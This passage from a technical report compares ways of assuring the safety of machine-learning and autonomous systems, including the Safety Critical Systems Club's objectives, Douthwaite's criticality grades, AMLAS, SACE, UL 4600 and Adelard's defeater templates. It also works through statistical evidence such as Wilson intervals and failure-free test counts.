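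The Safety Critical Systems Club cites IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, as an example of varying the techniques instead of the objectives. The standard lists techniques for each stage of software development and rates each one, from "not recommended" to "highly recommended", at four safety integrity levels. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to explain why. At the upper three levels, the standard recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

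Tables like these depend on wide agreement about which techniques work. The Club considers the engineering of autonomous systems too immature for this in many areas, but it sees some exceptions. For example, practitioners could adjust the objective on pre-processing using aviation's existing levels for qualifying software tools. Where no such scale exists, the Club advises practitioners to record any unused technique that could plausibly have added confidence, and to justify leaving it out. An independent assessor can then judge whether the evidence is strong enough. For a highly critical system, the justification would have to be very strong.

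This is close to the IEC 61508 rule, except that practitioners have to work out the list of techniques themselves. A team that has never heard of a technique will not record leaving it out. The duty to record omissions therefore works best for teams that are knowledgeable or have a knowledgeable assessor.

### The two-level illustration

An appendix to the 2022 edition shows how this might work for the 19 objectives at the computation level. It lists activities under two headings. "Basic" is the likely minimum in almost any circumstances, and suits a computation of very low criticality, such as one that a highly reliable subsystem monitors. "Very High" is a plausible maximum. The Safety Critical Systems Club has less confidence in these lists than in the objectives themselves. Counting the activities gives these totals:

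| Projection | Objectives | Activities at Basic | Activities at Very High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| Task | 7 | 8 | 35 |
| Algorithm | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Software | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hardware | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 81 |

All 19 objectives remain at Basic, but 14 of them each depend on a single activity. The Basic list has 30% as many activities as the Very High list. At grade 3 in Douthwaite's schedule, practitioners have to meet 29% of the objectives, including at least one from each view. The two percentages are close by coincidence, and one measures activities while the other measures objectives, but the two approaches can remove similar amounts of work.

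The two approaches differ less than they appear to, because their lists divide the subject differently. The Club's objectives are broad, so a practitioner can drop most of the activities under one and still claim to have addressed it. Many of Douthwaite's objectives are narrow enough to count as activities on the Club's list. For example, the Club has a single objective on choosing an appropriate type of algorithm. At Basic, the team justifies the choice with theoretical arguments. At Very High, it also needs empirical arguments, both for the choice and for the algorithm's settings. If the Club's objectives were as narrow as Douthwaite's, this one could easily have been three, and Basic would have required only one of them.

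The software entries make the difference even less clear. At Basic, one of the two activities is to develop the software to a standard equivalent to level D of DO-178C. Level D omits 45 of the objectives that apply at level A. A practitioner who follows the Club's illustration therefore keeps the objective on software standards but applies fewer development objectives than level A would require.

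A less critical part can still have to meet an objective without doing the activity that would have found a particular mistake. For example, the laboratory's single cut-off hid the 169 patients with strong positive results. The objective most likely to expose this is "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour." At the Very High level, the team explores the data with experts in the field, who might well ask why the laboratory treats weak and strong results alike. At the Basic level, the team only has to document how the data relates to the intended use and check typical samples, and a typical positive result would pass that check.

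Data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training, is another example. It can happen when records of the same patient appear in both, and it makes a model look better than it is. The Club lists protection against leakage only at Very High. At Basic, a team has to measure performance with common metrics such as accuracy and protect against over-fitting, where a model matches its training data too closely to work well on new cases. If the team doesn't check for leakage, its accuracy figure could be badly wrong, and it would be using that figure to meet the objective on measuring performance objectively. It is hard to see why a low grade should excuse this check, which takes an afternoon for many small data sets.

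The appendix also doesn't cover the 11 objectives at the architecture level or the 14 at the platform level. Practitioners must decide for themselves what counts as little effort for objectives such as recording data for investigators or making reasonable demands on users. The catalogue entry for the Safety Critical Systems Club's 2024 edition does not mention tailoring, so it is unclear whether that edition keeps the rule and the illustration.

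### One variable under both schemes

The disconnected-device variable is a good test because Douthwaite discusses it under both approaches. The severity of its failures is "negligible" in his case study, and he classes it as unrelated to safety. Both judgements depend on the device, since a disconnected ventilator could be fatal to a patient who needs it to breathe. But suppose the grade is right and nothing in the system acts on the variable.

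If the team meets fewer objectives, its record has one entry, on how the model behaves. The evidence for that entry has to be as compelling as it would be for anaphylaxis. If the team meets every objective with less evidence, its record has 17 entries, most of them thin. The records might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Objective for the variable | Record with one objective | Record with all 17 |
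|---|---|---|
| Why it has a fixed set of states | No entry | A nurse's note that a device is either attached or not |
| What its arrows assume | No entry | One engineer's reasons for each arrow |
| Whether its probabilities are accurate | No entry | The number of past disconnections, without further analysis |
| How the model behaves (the last dynamics objective) | A full set of tests, with the results and their limits | A few test cases |
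| The other 13 | No entry | A line or two each |

The longer record contains more information, but little of it would withstand scrutiny. Douthwaite suggests that a single item of "backing" evidence, based on someone's judgement, might be enough to justify the form of this variable. But he defines backing evidence as evidence that the direct evidence is sound. If there is no direct evidence, the item has nothing to back, and the team has kept the objective in name while showing very little.

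Now suppose the hospital decides to pause a drug pump whenever the model infers that a device has come loose. A wrong inference could interrupt treatment, so the variable's grade has to rise. The team with the short record must start on 16 objectives it has never considered, while the other team can strengthen its 17 existing entries. This is one reason Douthwaite concludes that practitioners should generally vary the evidence, even though he also proposes the schedule. He adds that this approach makes them consider every part of the system explicitly and should cope better with unusual applications and changes in the field.

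Both main sources favour keeping every objective. Douthwaite's reasons are more practical than the Club's and apply particularly well to learned models, which developers revise repeatedly. A nurse's note will save little work when the drug pump arrives, but the engineer's reasons for each arrow could save a lot, because they take minutes to write down at the time and may be impossible to recover once the engineer has left.

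However, an assessor who sees 17 entries marked as satisfied in the longer record may assume that somebody examined the variable properly. The short record avoids this mistake because 16 of the 17 entries are missing. The duty to record unused techniques helps. If the entry on accuracy also noted that the team had not checked how sensitive the model was to the probabilities, a reader would see how weakly the entry was supported. But the duty also adds work. The Safety Critical Systems Club's illustration has 57 activities that appear only at Very High, not counting two stricter versions of activities that a Basic team also performs. A Basic team that took the duty literally could have to explain why it left out all 57, and this might take longer than doing some of them.

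The two schemes also grade parts of different sizes. The Club calls for a separate level for each computation, each architecture and the platform, but does not mention separate levels for variables inside a computation. The disconnected-device variable belongs to the diagnosis model, which has the highest grade in Douthwaite's case study. Under the Club's rule, that whole model would probably count as Very High, and the variable would not qualify for fewer objectives. This makes sense for a neural network, but in a Bayesian network, treating all 37 variables alike would leave less time for the anaphylaxis variable. The difference in the size of the graded parts could affect the workload more than the rule on dropping objectives.

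### Superficial coverage

The Safety Critical Systems Club's allowance for "superficial" coverage is separate from its rule on criticality and applies even to a highly critical system.

For some objectives, keeping the objective is almost the same as dropping it. One of the Club's objectives is "Each algorithm variant is tested appropriately", but the hospital has only one version of its program. A practitioner following Douthwaite could drop the objective and one following the Club would keep it, but the assessor would read the same explanation in both records, that there is only one version to test.

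The Club sets a higher standard for the argument, which has to be structured and based on evidence. Writing one can take more effort than meeting the objective. At Basic, for example, the objective on supporting investigations after an incident requires only that the algorithm allow the most recent computation to be recorded. For the hospital program, this means being able to save the test result, the stored probabilities and the answer. Any sensible engineer would make that possible rather than write an argument for doing less. The high standard therefore discourages people from using the concession to avoid easy work.

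But the Club does not define "superficial". The Basic activities suggest a minimum at the computation level, but the other two levels have no such guide, so competent practitioners could reasonably disagree about whether a paragraph on users' training was enough. A fixed schedule avoids this disagreement by listing the objectives that apply, although the list may be wrong.

The clearest remaining difference is what counts as a reason for omitting an objective. Under Douthwaite's schedule, a low grade is enough, without written explanation, although he does want a clear rationale when an objective doesn't apply to a system. Under the Club's rule, the team has to address the objective itself, however briefly. A team could get much of the benefit of both by using the schedule and adding one line for each omitted objective, giving the fact about the system that makes the omission safe. For the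 disconnected-device variable, the team would write 16 short lines, mostly to record that nothing in the system acts on the variable. When the hospital connected the drug pump, an engineer could search for that statement and find every objective that needed reopening.

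## Whether each system's own safety argument should decide what applies

Engineers can start from the claim that a particular system is safe, break it into smaller claims, and do the work needed to support each one. An objective then applies if one of the claims depends on it. By contrast, a schedule of objectives and a rule against removing any of them both start from a list. Generic material is still useful as a pattern to fill in or a reminder of topics to consider.

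AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the University of York's method for machine-learning components, works this way. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a car that has to recognise stop signs.

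### Patterns with blanks to fill in

AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing a safety case. The main claim goes at the top, and lines lead down to smaller claims and from those to evidence. Other boxes hold the context, the assumptions and the reasons for each step.

The practitioner replaces the text in curly brackets in a pattern, much like the text in square brackets in Douthwaite's objectives. The top claim is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment." Unlike a list, the diagram shows what each claim supports and what would fail without it. Paterson and colleagues warn that engineers can create a danger by reusing an argument where it doesn't fit, and they see patterns as a way to separate the reusable part from the details of one application.

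The method has six stages, and engineers finish each one by filling in a pattern:

| Stage | What engineers do | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | Detect stop signs within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into requirements that suit a learned model | Reach a set score in rain, fog and glare |
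| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Remove German signs that UK roads don't have |
| 4. Learning | Train several models, choose one and record why | Start from a network that drove a truck |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data its developers haven't used | Find how much fog makes it fail |
| 6. Deployment | Check it on the real hardware and monitor it in use | Repeat the tests on the car's computer |

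AMLAS still has compulsory steps. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues use "shall" for anything a practitioner must do, and every component goes through all six stages. But what goes into each stage depends on the safety argument for the particular system.

### One requirement for a stop sign

The car's camera streams images to a learned object detector, which passes its results to a component that decides how to drive. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed.

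Paterson and colleagues start by asking how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many signs the car would pass in that distance. Each sign appears in many frames, so the car has several chances to detect it, but it must do so early enough to stop comfortably, even at its top speed on a bad road. From this they derive a requirement to detect any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where it is within 80 metres.

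The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation behind the 95% isn't shown. A tester could also misapply the figure. Suppose a detector never sees one sign in 20 but finds the others in every frame. If the tester pools the frames from all the signs, the detector scores about 95%, yet the car could drive past every sign the detector misses. The safety argument helps because a reviewer can trace the 95% back to the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and see that the pooled figure doesn't support that number.

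Two further requirements limit false detections to less than 1% of frames and errors in a sign's position to 1.2 metres. At 30 frames a second, the first would still allow a false stop sign about every three seconds. The detector is therefore safe only if another part of the car, the decision component, ignores isolated detections.

Stage 2 turns the requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how closely its boxes fit the signs. The model must reach the minimum across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

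The pattern includes a claim that these new requirements are a valid development of the original ones. This is the weakest part of the example. Two detectors could both score 0.90, one because it misses signs and the other because it reports signs that aren't there. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold is rarely enough, and say developers would have to show that the three original requirements still hold. They don't show this for the example, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

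The stage 3 requirements cover the data. One requires images of every viable combination of the six conditions, up to 1,728 with the settings given for each. The developers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. Another requires equal numbers of images of every sign in the Highway Code, but images of some wildlife warnings are scarce, so the developers merge those signs into one class.

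Strictly, merging the signs breaks the requirement. But it hardly affects the claim about stop signs, because a detector that confuses two wildlife warnings can still recognise a stop sign. An assessor with only a list would see a failed item, but one who reads the argument can see how little the failure affects the claim and might conclude that the requirement was too strict.

In stage 5, engineers use tests and mathematical proofs to look for the level of fog at which the model stops meeting its requirements. If the car will normally drive in less fog than that, the result supports the claim that the model is robust. In stage 6, the car needs a smaller software library than the one the developers used, and this library stores the model's numbers less precisely. This could make the detector worse, so engineers repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

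The stop-sign case is a demonstration on paper. Other teams have applied AMLAS to a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a wildfire alert system and automatic braking for pedestrians. Paterson and colleagues say these studies are some evidence that the method can be applied, mostly to supervised learning, and they are still evaluating it with further cases.

### Extending the method to the whole system

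*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a complete autonomous system. SACE has eight stages and 31 activities, and relies on AMLAS for the machine-learning components.

The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Engineers support it with one argument for the conditions the system was designed for and another for all other conditions. For the stop-sign car, the second argument would have to cover fog too thick for the detector. Engineers would show that the car recognises such fog and can keep the risk low, such as by slowing down and pulling over.

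The patterns also mark where a claim needs a separate argument for confidence. The list of hazardous scenarios is one such place, because an argument that the car handles every listed scenario gives little assurance of safety if the list is incomplete.

Hawkins and colleagues present the top-level pattern as a general form and don't mandate its structure. SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and it doesn't cover managing safety once the system is in use. They recommend that readers also know other guidance, including the American standard UL 4600 and the Safety Critical Systems Club's 2022 list, so even people who prefer arguments expect practitioners to have a list available.

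### Prompts in UL 4600

UL 4600 combines the two. It requires a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence, and provides long lists of topics for the safety case to address, called prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended. The lists are for light road vehicles, though many of the prompts would suit other systems. In *Intent and key principles*, UL, which publishes the standard, says it expects later standards to tailor UL 4600 to specialised products.

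*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide last updated in September 2021, was written by a principal contributor to the standard. It explains that developers may leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle and add others that their design needs. Whether a topic can be left out depends on the vehicle, so a team whose car uses machine learning could not skip a prompt on training data just because it considered the machine-learning component unimportant. The guide doesn't explain what rationale each grade of prompt requires. Its writer stresses that it doesn't replace the standard, so practitioners have to take the exact rule for each grade from the standard's text.

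An independent assessor must check the safety case but can work for the same company as the developers. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while people in the development team assess its technical content. An assessor who keeps to this division might confirm that each omission has a reason without judging whether the reason is good.

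A prompt is more useful when it is specific. When the Safety Critical Systems Club compared its objectives with a 2019 draft of UL 4600, it found that the draft explicitly mentioned animals. The Club's objectives refer to the environment and leave the practitioner to work out what that includes. Someone writing a safety case for a city car could easily forget police horses, and the word "animals" is a better reminder of them than "environment".

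*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 as complementary frameworks for automated driving.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) similarly combines a safety argument with existing rules. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that a system is safe. UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification, says the document addresses AI malfunctions by tailoring the relevant clauses of ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the document to an example learned object detector, with each phase contributing to an assurance argument.

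### Templates that invite objections

Prompts suggest what to include in a safety argument. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, also looked for ways to attack one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote Adelard's templates for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, learned sensors and changes over time. Dstl had already supported work by Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019). *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, their paper, discusses which generic arguments people can and cannot make about such systems.

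Bloomfield and colleagues want templates for machine learning to act as what they call scaffolding, with enough discussion for users to adapt them. This falls between a template for a will, which needs only names and other details because a lawyer has already done the thinking, and a blank word-processor document, which provides a layout and leaves the thinking to the user.

They use "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not be supported. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim that may still be true. Suppose the hospital supports its stored disease rate of 0.01 with an audit of patient records. A larger audit of the same patients that finds a rate of 0.02 would be a rebutting defeater. Learning that the original records came from a specialist clinic would be an undercutting defeater, because the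 rate might still be right by chance.

The practitioner has to answer each defeater, usually by adding claims and evidence, so the safety case grows as people criticise it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for defeaters in personal bias, poor test coverage and hazards that the case doesn't address. The practitioner can also write a counter-case to try to refute the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops on defeaters with defence staff and with outside experts from the United States and Germany.

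Estimating how much doubt remains is harder. One of their diagrams combines confidence in a claim with the doubts about it, but they describe the calculation as a research topic. Often, people simply judge whether each doubt is still significant.

The templates also use side claims, which state why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. Suppose the hospital argues that its recommendations are safe because the stored disease rate and the test's error rates are right. The side claim would be that nothing else could make a recommendation wrong. This is false when the laboratory uses a single cut-off, which hid the 169 strong positive results even though every stored number was right. A reviewer who had to examine the side claim would have a good chance of finding the mistake. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams for brevity, but say that a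 real safety case would need them.

### What an argument can miss

The best reason to let the argument decide is that nobody then does work only because it is on a list. The same kind of work can be essential for one purpose and unhelpful for another. For example, Paterson and colleagues want balanced data, with enough examples of each class, for developing a model but not for verifying it, where the data should include disproportionately many difficult cases. Applying a general rule about balanced data to both would make verification easier than it should be.

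A safety argument can also account for safeguards elsewhere in the system. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues let engineers set weaker requirements for a learned component if a conventional component backs it up. They also want engineers to consider human oversight, including people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. If the hospital's program starts cancelling follow-up appointments automatically, every claim that relied on a doctor's judgement fails. The argument shows which claims those are, whereas a criticality grade would show only that the program had become more dangerous.

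However, an argument can leave out a topic because its author never thought of it. The top claim in AMLAS depends on an explicit assumption that the wider safety process has found the right requirements for the component. If that assumption is wrong, engineers can support every claim below the top one and still have an unsafe component.

This happened when a team applied AMLAS to a program that helps diagnose prostate cancer, which is now in clinical use and undergoing trials. According to Paterson and colleagues, hazardous conditions that the team had not identified during design emerged during deployment. In one of them, the program correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue on its map. The team had to re-evaluate its hazard analysis. The original argument did not cover these conditions, although AMLAS does, to its credit, require engineers to keep checking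 for such problems.

Defeaters help only partly. A reviewer can reasonably doubt that any argument is complete, but to act on that doubt, somebody has to think of what is missing. Reviewers differ in how well they do this.

A generic list written by other people can serve as a cross-check. After drafting the argument, the practitioner goes through the list and, for each objective, either finds the claim that covers it or explains why the system doesn't need one. The Safety Critical Systems Club compared its own objectives with York's Body of Knowledge, an argument structure for whole autonomous systems, and thinks that using different approaches to much the same question helps to avoid oversights. It found matches for all its objectives except the four on the software and hardware used for the computation. An engineer who relied only on the Body of Knowledge might therefore have overlooked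 the less precise software library in the stop-sign car.

This check takes less work than producing full evidence for every objective, since many answers will be a line long. But it cannot find a topic missing from both the list and the argument. The under-marked tissue map may be an example, because it's hard to find an objective on the Club's list that would have led someone directly to it.

### AMLAS compared with the Club's list

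The Safety Critical Systems Club compared its 2022 list of objectives with the first version of AMLAS, which has 18 objectives across six stages. The Club set aside the six objectives about writing the argument because it doesn't prescribe any form of argument. It found related objectives on its own list for the other 12 and concluded that the list suitably covers the topics in AMLAS.

The match is looser on data requirements and verification. The Club acknowledges that it has no specific focus on data requirements and relies on its objective that the data should capture the required behaviour. A team that used only the Club's list might never write down which combinations of rain, fog and glare its images must include. For verification, AMLAS requires engineers to collect and manage the data independently of the model's developers, while the Club's definition allows this data to overlap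 with development data. Any overlap would make it a weaker test of how the model performs on new cases.

The Club didn't do the comparison in the other direction, but its notes give some idea of what it would show. In them, the Club matches 21 of its 44 objectives to something in AMLAS. The other 23 include every objective on people, adaptation and interacting items such as the hospital's booking system, as well as those on keeping records for investigators. The Club gave many of its matches only as examples, so AMLAS may also cover some of these 23 topics, and it certainly covers human oversight. But AMLAS deals with one component and leaves much of the rest to the wider safety process, so a practitioner who uses it could start the cross-check with these 23 objectives.

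The two are also less independent than they look. Paterson and colleagues say that a survey by Ashmore and others provided the initial basis for AMLAS. Ashmore also co-wrote the Club's first edition.

The comparison is also getting old. The Safety Critical Systems Club removed it from later editions, saying it is now confident in the list's content. The Club doesn't plan to update the comparison. Its working group still reviews new guidance informally, but a practitioner who wants to check the list against the 2025 account of AMLAS has to redo the matching.

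## What evidence justifies leaving an objective out or meeting it with less

Whether practitioners start from a list or from a safety argument, they eventually have to explain why an objective doesn't apply, or why thin evidence for it is enough. Douthwaite wants the rationale to be clear and compelling but doesn't define what would make it so. The explanations people are likely to give fall into five groups (the grouping is this report's own):

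| Reason | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system has no such part | An inspection of the system as people use it, and a way to notice if the part appears later |
| Another objective covers the concern | A check that the work done for the other objective would expose the same errors |
| The part matters little | An analysis of everything that uses the part's output |
| The rest of the system tolerates the failure | Tests of the safeguard, and an analysis of what could defeat it and the part together |
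| The objective is too hard to meet | No evidence would be enough, because difficulty doesn't reduce the risk |

The easiest reason to check is that the system lacks the part an objective covers, but this can stop being true. At the hospital that updates its tables every January, for example, an inspection of the program's code would find no learning algorithm, because the learning happens in a spreadsheet.

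Two objectives overlap only if the same work would expose the same mistakes. Similar wording is poor evidence of this, and overlap is easy to overestimate. For example, thorough tests of the code may not cover the model that runs on it. Douthwaite cites DeepXplore, a study of deep-learning systems for autonomous vehicles, in which tests that exercised all the code explored less than 10% of the model's possible behaviour.

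To show that a part matters little, the team has to trace where its output goes. In a Bayesian network, this includes tracing how a variable influences others, which can be hard to tell from the diagram. Some analyses can prove that one group of variables never affects another under stated conditions. Douthwaite suggests using such proofs to separate safety-related variables from those with little evidence behind them.

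### Safeguards and difficult objectives

A safeguard can justify weaker evidence for the part it protects, but only if the two tend to fail on different cases. Suppose a diagnostic program and the doctor who checks it each miss 1 case in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same case about once in 10,000. But suppose 1% of cases are unusual, and the program and the doctor each miss 80% of those and 0.2% of the rest. Each still misses about 1 case in 100, but both miss the same case about once in 156.

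Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a hard case is likely to make both channels of a duplicated system fail. They regard setting a reliability requirement for each channel as an unsolved problem. A team that relies on a safeguard should therefore test it on the cases that the protected part gets wrong, because results from ordinary cases could make the safeguard look much better than it is.

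Objectives are often difficult to meet, so it is tempting to use difficulty as a reason for leaving one out or meeting it with less. Douthwaite discusses a published ecological model that includes a variable for the diversity of a fish population, which the developers had not measured. Expert opinion was likely to be the only evidence available for the variable's mathematical form. In his illustration, the variable has grade 4, the least critical, and the evidence is two independent opinions. He also questions whether a practitioner should accept such a variable in the model at all.

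A team in this position could remove the part, add a safeguard, find another kind of evidence or restrict how people use the system. Zhao and colleagues say an operator can accept the risk of a system with insufficient evidence if restrictions keep that risk as small as possible, and can relax the restrictions as confidence grows. In every case, the objective should stay on the record as unmet until somebody meets it. If the team deletes it, the person who accepts the risk may not know that the risk exists.

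### Types and roles of evidence

Douthwaite divides evidence into three types, which he adapted from earlier work on safety:

- Deterministic evidence relies on logic and proof, such as a proof that a variable cannot affect a diagnosis.
- Statistical evidence relies on data and probabilities, such as a model's results on patients whose records its developers did not use.
- Qualitative evidence relies on standards, reviews and judgement. For example, a specialist might go through a network's arrows one by one.

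He also classifies each item by its role, as backing evidence (mentioned earlier), direct evidence, which shows that the team has met the objective, or reinforcing evidence, which shows that direct evidence can support a more demanding requirement than it could alone.

Douthwaite generally prefers direct, deterministic evidence, then statistical evidence, then qualitative evidence. Teams can't apply this ranking mechanically, because a proof about a model can mislead if the model is wrong. For example, it is easy to prove that the errors of the hospital's two blood tests are independent in its network, even if the second test actually repeats the first. A laboratory technician's opinion would then be better evidence than the proof. The types of evidence also overlap. Douthwaite's table of techniques lists the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two common scores for comparing models,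 as both statistical and deterministic.

He wants practitioners to record how directly each item of evidence addresses the objective and how much of the objective it covers. They should also record whether it is independent of the other evidence, how likely it is to contain errors, and how easily someone else could reproduce it. This is particularly useful when a team has little evidence. In his intensive-care example, one statistical analysis supports the chosen form of the anaphylaxis variable and another shows that this form doesn't harm the model's performance. If both use the same patient records, they share any bias in those records and provide weaker support than two separate studies would.

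Teams can't settle all this at the start. Douthwaite describes a loop in which the practitioner pairs each generic objective with techniques that might support it, then revises both as the design develops. The fish model's developers, for example, could consult experts but had no data on that variable. A drug-discovery network can have the opposite problem, with plenty of data but some variables that have no meaning an expert could recognise. The generic objective of justifying a variable's form would therefore lead to interviews in the first project and to statistical tests and proofs in the second. The loop also includes criticality, so if the grade changes, the practitioner reassesses whether the evidence is strong enough.

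### How much data each grade needs

Statistical evidence makes it possible to say how much less is enough. Douthwaite gives the example of a system that diagnoses critically ill patients and can administer drugs. Of 100 patient records, 67 show no sign of a particular condition, so the model stores a probability of 67%. Another 100 records might give a different figure. He measures this uncertainty with the Wilson interval:

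(p + t/2 ± √(p(1 − p)t + t²/4)) / (1 + t), where t = z²/n

Here p is the estimated probability, n is the number of records, and z depends on the confidence level. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, and the interval runs from 57.3% to 75.4%.

The next step is to find how wrong the number could be without affecting treatment. Douthwaite uses Chan's technique to calculate how far a stored probability can move before the model's output changes. In this example, the output stays the same if the probability is between 50% and 81%. The evidence is good enough if the whole interval lies within those limits.

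Criticality then determines the confidence level. The table gives his intervals for this example and for the patient history variable in his intensive-care case study, for which he assumes 50 records and an estimate of 66%. The last column, newly calculated from the same formula, gives the approximate number of records needed to stay within the limits if the estimate remains at 66%.

| Grade | Confidence level | Interval from 100 records | Interval from 50 records | Records needed |
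|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 61.4% to 72.1% | 57.9% to 73.2% | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 59.0% to 74.2% | 54.4% to 75.9% | 27 |
| 2 | 95% | 57.3% to 75.4% | 52.1% to 77.7% | 38 |
| 1 | 99% | 54.2% to 77.7% | 47.8% to 80.4% | 65 |
| 0 | 99.9% | 50.5% to 80.1% | 42.9% to 83.3% | 106 |

With 100 records, the evidence is good enough at every grade, though only just at grade 0. With 50 records and the same borrowed limits, it fails at grades 1 and 0.

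The team keeps the accuracy objective at every grade, but the least critical variable needs only about an eighth of the data that the most critical one does. An assessor can also check the reasoning, which is harder when a team just says that its evidence is proportionate. However, 75% confidence is a low standard, since about one in four such intervals would miss the true value. The calculation also assumes that the records come from the right patients. If they come from the wrong clinic, collecting more of them would not help.

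Douthwaite presents the confidence levels as examples and advises against fixing numerical targets before knowing the details of a model. A general target is needlessly strict for networks that are barely sensitive to errors in their stored probabilities, and too lenient for networks that are highly sensitive to them.

### Which error would change the decision

Earlier calculations took the hospital program's false-alarm rate of 0.05 as known. Suppose the laboratory estimated it from 200 healthy people, 10 of whom tested positive. The 95% interval is about 0.05 plus or minus 0.03. With 100 positives among 2,000 healthy people, it would be about 0.05 plus or minus 0.01.

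To judge whether either is narrow enough, the hospital needs to know what false-alarm rate would change the program's recommendation. With a prior of 0.01 and a detection rate of 0.9, the probability of disease after a positive test is:

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99 × false-alarm rate)

This reaches the 20% threshold for a scan when the false-alarm rate is about 3.6%. At any lower rate, a patient who tests positive should have a scan, so the program is wrong to recommend no follow-up.

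For 200 people, the Wilson interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. It includes 3.6%, so we can't tell from the study whether these patients need scans. For 2,000 people, it runs from 4.1% to 6.0%, and the recommendation is the same at every value in that range. About 725 people would have been enough at 95% confidence, and about 1,250 at 99%. At 99.9%, 2,000 would be slightly too few.

Only an error in one direction matters here. If the true rate were 9%, a positive test would be even weaker evidence than the program assumes, and recommending no follow-up would still be right. Requiring the rate to be known to within 0.01 in both directions would therefore be stricter than necessary in one of them.

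Checking one number at a time can give false reassurance. The hospital's audit of 10,000 patients puts the prior between about 0.8% and 1.2%, and the program's recommendation is the same across that range if the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. But if the prior is at the top of its range and the false-alarm rate is at the bottom of the range from the 2,000-person study, the probability after a positive test is about 21%, which is high enough that the patient should have a scan. Each study would still pass if checked by itself. Both numbers are unlikely to be that far off at once, but a large network has hundreds of numbers that could combine in this way. Douthwaite acknowledges that his example is extremely simple and that more complex models may need other techniques.

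### How far a clean test run can go

A team may want to skip detailed work on a model because the finished system has passed all its tests. The strength of this argument depends on the number of tests. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 299 independent trials in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. Passing all 299 therefore supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the team needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim.

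The number of failure-free trials needed to support a claimed failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure. A thousand aircraft would still need more than three centuries, and the design would be out of service by then.

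Strictly speaking, the count also has to start again whenever the system changes, because the usual calculations assume a fixed system in an unchanging environment, as Zhao and colleagues point out. This is awkward for learned models, which developers revise often.

The trials must also represent real use. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a screening program misses fewer than 1% of people with a disease that 1% of its patients have. A random sample of 300 patients would include only about three with the disease, so the hospital would need to test about 30,000 patients to include 300 who have it. The hospital couldn't rely on overall accuracy instead, because a program that told everyone they were healthy would be right for 99% of patients.

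In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) base their reliability estimates on an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. They combine it with evidence of robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input alter the model's answer. The profile also needs evidence. If a hospital starts screening younger patients, an estimate based on the old profile may no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

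### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Test results can support a stronger claim when the team already has good reasons to trust the system. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to combine those reasons with the test results. The assessor makes a limited statement, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. Many beliefs about the failure rate would fit this statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion after testing.

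A simplified calculation with only two possible failure rates shows why pessimism matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the rate is 1 in 10,000, and thinks that otherwise it is 1 in 100. After 300 clean trials, the doubt falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If the alternative is instead 1 in 300, the doubt falls only to about 4%, because a system that bad has a fair chance of passing 300 trials. A failure rate high enough to matter but low enough for the tests to miss weakens the conclusion most.

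Starting confidence also makes a big difference. If the assessor begins only 50% confident and the alternative is 1 in 300, about 27% doubt remains after the same 300 trials. Zhao and colleagues expect the starting confidence to come from development work, such as formal checks of robustness. A team that leaves out objectives may therefore have to do more testing to reach the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that turning development work into a defensible starting figure is still difficult.

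### From an aircraft hazard to a network's error rate

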